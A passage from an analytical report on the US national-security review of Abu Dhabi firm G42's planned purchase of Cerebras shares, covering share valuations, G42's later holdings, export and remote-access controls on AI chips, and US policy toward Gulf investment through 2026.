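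| Date | Source of the price | Price per share | Value of 22,851,296 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | G42's agreed price | $14.66 | $335 million |
| December 2024 | Cerebras's own valuation | $30.56 | $698 million |
| September 2025 | Private round | $36.23 | $828 million |
| January 2026 | Private round | $89.02 | $2.03 billion |
| May 2026 | Public offering | $185.00 | $4.23 billion |

The last figure slightly overstates what G42 missed. If G42 had bought the shares, Cerebras would have had about a tenth more stock for the same total value, and G42's holding would have been worth nearer $3.9 billion. The shares later fell, closing about 46 percent below the offer price at the end of November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026). At that price, G42's 22.85 million shares would have been worth about $2.3 billion,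 almost seven times what it would have paid.

### What G42 owns now

Reports conflict on whether G42 still owns any of Cerebras. On December 22, 2025, Semafor reported that Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, and CW Pakistan later wrote that G42 had sold its 1 percent stake. But when Cerebras went public, Circuit reported that G42 stood to make a large paper gain on the same stake. Later shareholder listings also show G42 holding about 3.5 million shares.

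G42 became a shareholder again, if it had ever stopped being one. In December 2025 Cerebras gave it a warrant, which carried the right to buy 1,857,516 Class N shares at one cent each. G42 used it in full in January 2026, paying less than $19,000 for shares that Cerebras valued at $152.4 million. The warrant expired five days after it was issued, so Cerebras must have issued it in the last days of December, after Semafor's report.

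G42 probably kept its 2021 stake, though this is less certain. The warrant alone falls far short of 3.5 million shares, but adding the roughly 1.44 million shares that $40 million would have bought in 2021 brings the total to about 3.3 million. G42 is absent from the prospectus's table of shareholders, but the table lists only those with more than 5 percent, so a holding of 1 percent would not appear there. Semafor's report may reflect only G42's removal from the 2024 share agreement. A holding of 3.3 to 3.5 million shares is about 1.5 percent of the company and was worth $610 million to $650 million at the offer price.

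All of G42's shares may be non-voting. Cerebras (2026) reported 3,682,000 non-voting Class N shares outstanding in June 2026, enough to cover G42's whole holding, but did not report how many of them G42 held. If G42 instead kept its 2021 shares in their original form, they would have become Class B stock, which carries 20 votes a share.

Cerebras treats the warrant as a sales incentive and will deduct its value from revenue as G42 makes purchases, possibly until October 2031. In the same month that it issued G42's warrant, it gave OpenAI one for up to 33.4 million Class N shares, also at almost no cost, so by then it was using shares to win large orders from other customers too. The G42 warrant also looks a little like the "economic solution" that the companies had once promised to seek, though a sales incentive is the simpler explanation. If it was meant as compensation, it was modest, because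 at the same valuation G42 would have made about $1.5 billion on the Primary Purchase, ten times what the warrant was worth.

Abu Dhabi money also reached Cerebras through a fund called Alpha Wave Ventures II, which bought 3,069,577 shares in September 2024, the month G42 gave up its votes. Unlike G42's shares, the fund's carried votes. Its general partner is a joint venture between Alpha Wave Global, a New York investment firm, and Lunate, the Abu Dhabi firm that had taken over G42's China fund. In March 2026 the fund held about 8.1 million shares, more than twice G42's probable holding. Cerebras says that Alpha Wave Global's chairman, Richard Gerson, may be deemed to control how the fund votes, so Lunate's involvement is not evidence that Abu Dhabi directs the stake.

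## What the review could reach, and what it showed about Gulf capital

G42 could benefit from Cerebras by owning shares in the company, importing its machines, or using machines in the United States from abroad. CFIUS screens share purchases, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips. Remote use had almost no controls of its own, even though all the machines G42 had bought by 2024 were in the United States or on their way to sites there.

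| What G42 could gain | US control in 2024 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in Cerebras | CFIUS review | CFIUS review, with a promised fast track for some investors |
| Machines in the UAE | Export licence | No licence needed for G42 until April 2027 |
| Remote use of machines in the US | None specific; Commerce had proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Still only a proposal in May 2026 |

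### Where the machines are

By September 2024 Cerebras had a licence to export its CS-2 systems to G42 in the UAE, but G42 had not needed it. According to *Risk Factors*, every system G42 had bought or ordered was in the United States or would go there, and domestic sales require no export licence. For an Emirati company, the licence requirement depended on where the chips went. The Commerce Department looked at ownership only for buyers based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Those buyers needed a licence even if the chips were going to a different foreign country.

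Export controls therefore missed most of G42's computing. In autumn 2024 the company had four times as much capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion* (2025). It had trained Jais in California, and because a finished model is a set of files, G42 could copy it to Abu Dhabi without importing the supercomputer that trained it.

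In January 2024 Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. This was still a proposal when Cerebras went public in May 2026. It would probably have changed little for G42, because Cerebras already knew who its main customer was, and providers would have had to report such training but not get permission for it. It might have told officials more about the outside customers who rented Condor Galaxy's spare capacity. Cerebras was also watching the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to the use of chips over a network.

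By May 2026 Cerebras had licences to send CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 systems to G42 and MBZUAI in the UAE. The licences require Cerebras and the customer to take strict precautions against diversion, and Commerce can revoke them even after Cerebras has built the machines. The passage on these licences no longer includes the 2024 assurance that G42's systems are all in the United States. The omission is weak evidence that Cerebras has shipped systems to the UAE, since a licence only permits an export.

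In October 2025, Cerebras wanted 40 megawatts of capacity in Abu Dhabi and planned to increase its UAE staff from 18 to 50. That capacity could power 1,600 of its machines at about 25 kilowatts each, not counting cooling, or eight times the number in the first three Condor Galaxy clusters. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that G42 has also signed an agreement to deploy a Cerebras-powered supercomputer in India. Neither that article nor the report of the Abu Dhabi plans shows that a machine is running yet.

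### Microsoft's investment in G42

In April 2024, a month before G42 agreed to buy the Cerebras shares, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. CFIUS could not review that deal because it screens foreign investment in American companies, and G42 is based in Abu Dhabi.

Washington still won substantial concessions. To get the investment cleared, G42 had to cut off Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the US government, according to a Reuters report carried by CP24, *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. US officials probably had leverage because G42 needed American chips and cloud services that it could not easily replace.

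The known concessions in the Cerebras case were narrower, covering G42's votes, its place in the share agreement and the terms of one supply contract. None dealt with who could log in to Condor Galaxy or what G42 could do with models it trained there. G42 may already have given assurances on those points in its agreement with the government, which would have given CFIUS less reason to ask for them, but the text of that agreement is secret.

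### US policy on Gulf money and chips since 2025

In February 2025 President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum that promised to "fast-track" investment from friendly countries and tightened restrictions on Chinese money. Investors would get easier treatment the further they kept from China, which made G42 an awkward candidate. In May 2025, after the Cerebras review had ended, the Treasury announced that it would set up the fast track and collect information from trusted investors before they filed.

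Policy toward the Gulf soon loosened under Trump, most of all on chips. Jason Chipman, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, had expected Trump's team to "build on Biden's efforts to aggressively evaluate inbound and outbound investment", especially where China was involved.

In May 2025 Commerce dropped the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most countries. Days later Trump attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, with G42 leading the consortium (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Some people in Washington worried that the technology would reach China. National Security Council spokesman James Hewitt replied that leading in AI and keeping technology from adversaries were "not mutually exclusive" (Axios, *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*,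 2025).

The chips came slowly because an older licence requirement for the UAE still applied. The first approvals for Nvidia exports reportedly left G42 out (Semafor, *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). In November 2025 Commerce allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). G42 had earlier sought 100,000 a year, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Even the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favours exports to the Gulf, raised the question of making those requirements public.

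In February 2026 G42 offered to let American policymakers see who was using its computing clusters in the UAE. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the company would use "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications", according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). The plan directly addresses remote use, but it is voluntary. Helberg described it only for clusters in the UAE, so it would not cover the American sites where Cerebras built Condor Galaxy.

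The biggest change came on July 10, 2026, when Commerce moved the UAE into an export category that includes close American allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the move to the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in the war with Iran. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) emphasises that most companies in the UAE still need a licence for advanced chips. Emirati government agencies, eight large American technology companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are exempt from that requirement.

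By 2026 Washington was encouraging Americans to buy G42, two years after it was examining G42's purchase of part of Cerebras. G42's exemption under the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) expires on April 6, 2027, and G42 must become an American company by then or apply for approval again. The rule does not define what would make G42 American. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of the company. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling them some shares, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

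Cerebras can now ship to G42 without a licence, but perhaps not to MBZUAI, the university that is its larger customer, because MBZUAI is not on the list of approved buyers. Government agencies are exempt, but state-owned companies and organizations that receive government grants are not, so the university's position is unclear. Cerebras is not on the list either, and would probably still need permission to run its own data centre in Abu Dhabi.

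Just Security's analysis criticises the rule for removing limits on Chinese users' remote access to Emirati data centres. Commerce had imposed those limits through conditions in its export licences, so they disappear when a buyer no longer needs a licence. The analysis exaggerates when it calls G42's access "near-unfettered", since the exemption lasts nine months and separate controls on dangerous uses and users remain. But the concern about remote access is serious, because a Chinese company could use the chips without smuggling them.

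Senator Elizabeth Warren wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the export rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story. Commerce also promised to look favourably on chip applications involving MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment firm. MGX had used a cryptocurrency linked to Trump's family for a $2 billion investment. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had separately bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. These dealings make the official security reasons harder to accept without question, though they don't prove that money influenced the rule.

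### What CFIUS has not disclosed

CFIUS has not disclosed what worried it about the Cerebras purchase, and the Treasury would not discuss the case. The press pointed to China. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras may postpone IPO as US government investigates potential AI tech transfer*, which summarised a Reuters report in October 2024, described a fear that G42 could pass AI technology to places under US export restrictions. The changes to the supply contract suggest that CFIUS may also have been concerned about G42's influence as a customer.

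It is also unclear whether the committee approved the purchase. GovConExec's *CFIUS Approves Cerebras Systems Shares Sale to UAE-Based AI Firm G42* reported that it did, but EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* (2025) reported that the switch to non-voting shares had made clearance unnecessary. Feldman's LinkedIn post thanking the president and the UAE's leadership is consistent with both accounts.

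In April 2025 the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) announced that CFIUS had cleared another Gulf investment from the same weeks, by the Saudi company Mawarid in the American aerospace firm Sceye. The committee had found "no unresolved national security issues", which is close to its standard wording for clearing a deal. Cerebras said only that it had resolved "all open issues", and its later filings describe a withdrawal. CFIUS therefore probably let the notice end without formally approving G42's purchase, though it may have told the companies privately that it had no objection.

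Any conditions are also not public. Outsiders can't tell whether CFIUS could have enforced the companies' promises to change their contracts, or whether the companies made other promises.

### Did the review achieve anything?

Supporters of the review can point out that G42 got none of the 22.85 million shares, and that CFIUS never needed a presidential order to stop it. G42's votes would also have mattered more than they seemed to in 2024. When Cerebras went public, its Class B shares, which have 20 votes each, held 99.2 percent of the voting power. G42's voting shares would presumably have become Class B, giving it roughly a tenth of all votes. The shares it received through its warrant in January 2026 carry no votes.

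CFIUS deserves only part of the credit for this. It appears to have been willing to let G42 buy the shares without voting rights, and the sale failed only afterwards, when Cerebras could get a much better price elsewhere. The review also did not keep other Abu Dhabi money out of the voting stock. Alpha Wave Ventures II, whose general partner is partly owned by Lunate, bought voting shares during the review.

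Critics can say that the review delayed Cerebras by months and left it just as dependent on the UAE. MBZUAI's orders support this criticism. In September 2024 the university agreed to buy $350 million of systems as part of G42's existing $1.43 billion commitment, according to Al Bayan's *كيف حول الاستثمار الإماراتي شركة خاسرة إلى جوهرة تكنولوجية في أمريكا؟* (2026). At least at first, MBZUAI was taking over part of G42's order, so its purchases were weak evidence that Cerebras had found new demand.

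CFIUS was not responsible for finding Cerebras more customers. Its review delayed Cerebras but left the company's other shareholders with a much larger part of the later gains. Without the review, Cerebras would probably have had to sell G42 about a seventh of the company for less than half the price private investors were paying by September 2025.

The delay was partly due to staffing. The purchase had appeared close to approval in late 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by CP24, but by March 2025 the new administration had not filled the Treasury post that oversees CFIUS. Career staff had the authority to approve the deal, but several lawyers said G42's past ties to Huawei made approving it politically risky. Jim Secreto, a Treasury and Commerce official under Biden, said staff would "naturally want to brief incoming policymakers and get their sign off".

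The vacancy explains the last two months of the review better than the first six, which took place under Biden. CFIUS agreed to the withdrawal two days after Reuters published its story, so the vacancy was probably not the only obstacle. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025) argued that the stake would have been an issue "no matter who was in power", and the dates support that. It is harder to test whether political favour played a part. 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, invested in Cerebras's autumn 2025 funding round, too late to explain how the review ended.

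The most persuasive criticism is that the government was policing the wrong thing. G42's influence came mostly from its orders, which CFIUS does not screen. Officials were worried about G42's Cerebras supercomputers before the share purchase existed, as Tom's Hardware's *China could have access to the largest AI chips ever made* reported, and G42 did not need shares to use them. According to Al Bayan, Helberg told members of Congress that the Emiratis had brought Cerebras back almost from the dead, and offered this as an example of what Emirati investment could do. But G42 had paid only $40 million for its original stake. In May 2024 alone it paid $300 million in advance for machines, nearly as much as all the cash Cerebras's operations generated in the first half of that year.

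The criticism is less convincing as an argument against reviewing the shares at all. A large shareholder might learn about future chips that a customer never sees. The share purchase also gave officials a reason to examine the whole relationship, including the supply contract. Export law gave them no such reason at the time because the machines were in the United States. Officials may have used the review to address G42's influence as a customer indirectly, though this is an inference. That approach depended on G42 wanting more shares, since G42 could have kept buying machines and using them remotely without giving CFIUS a purchase to review.
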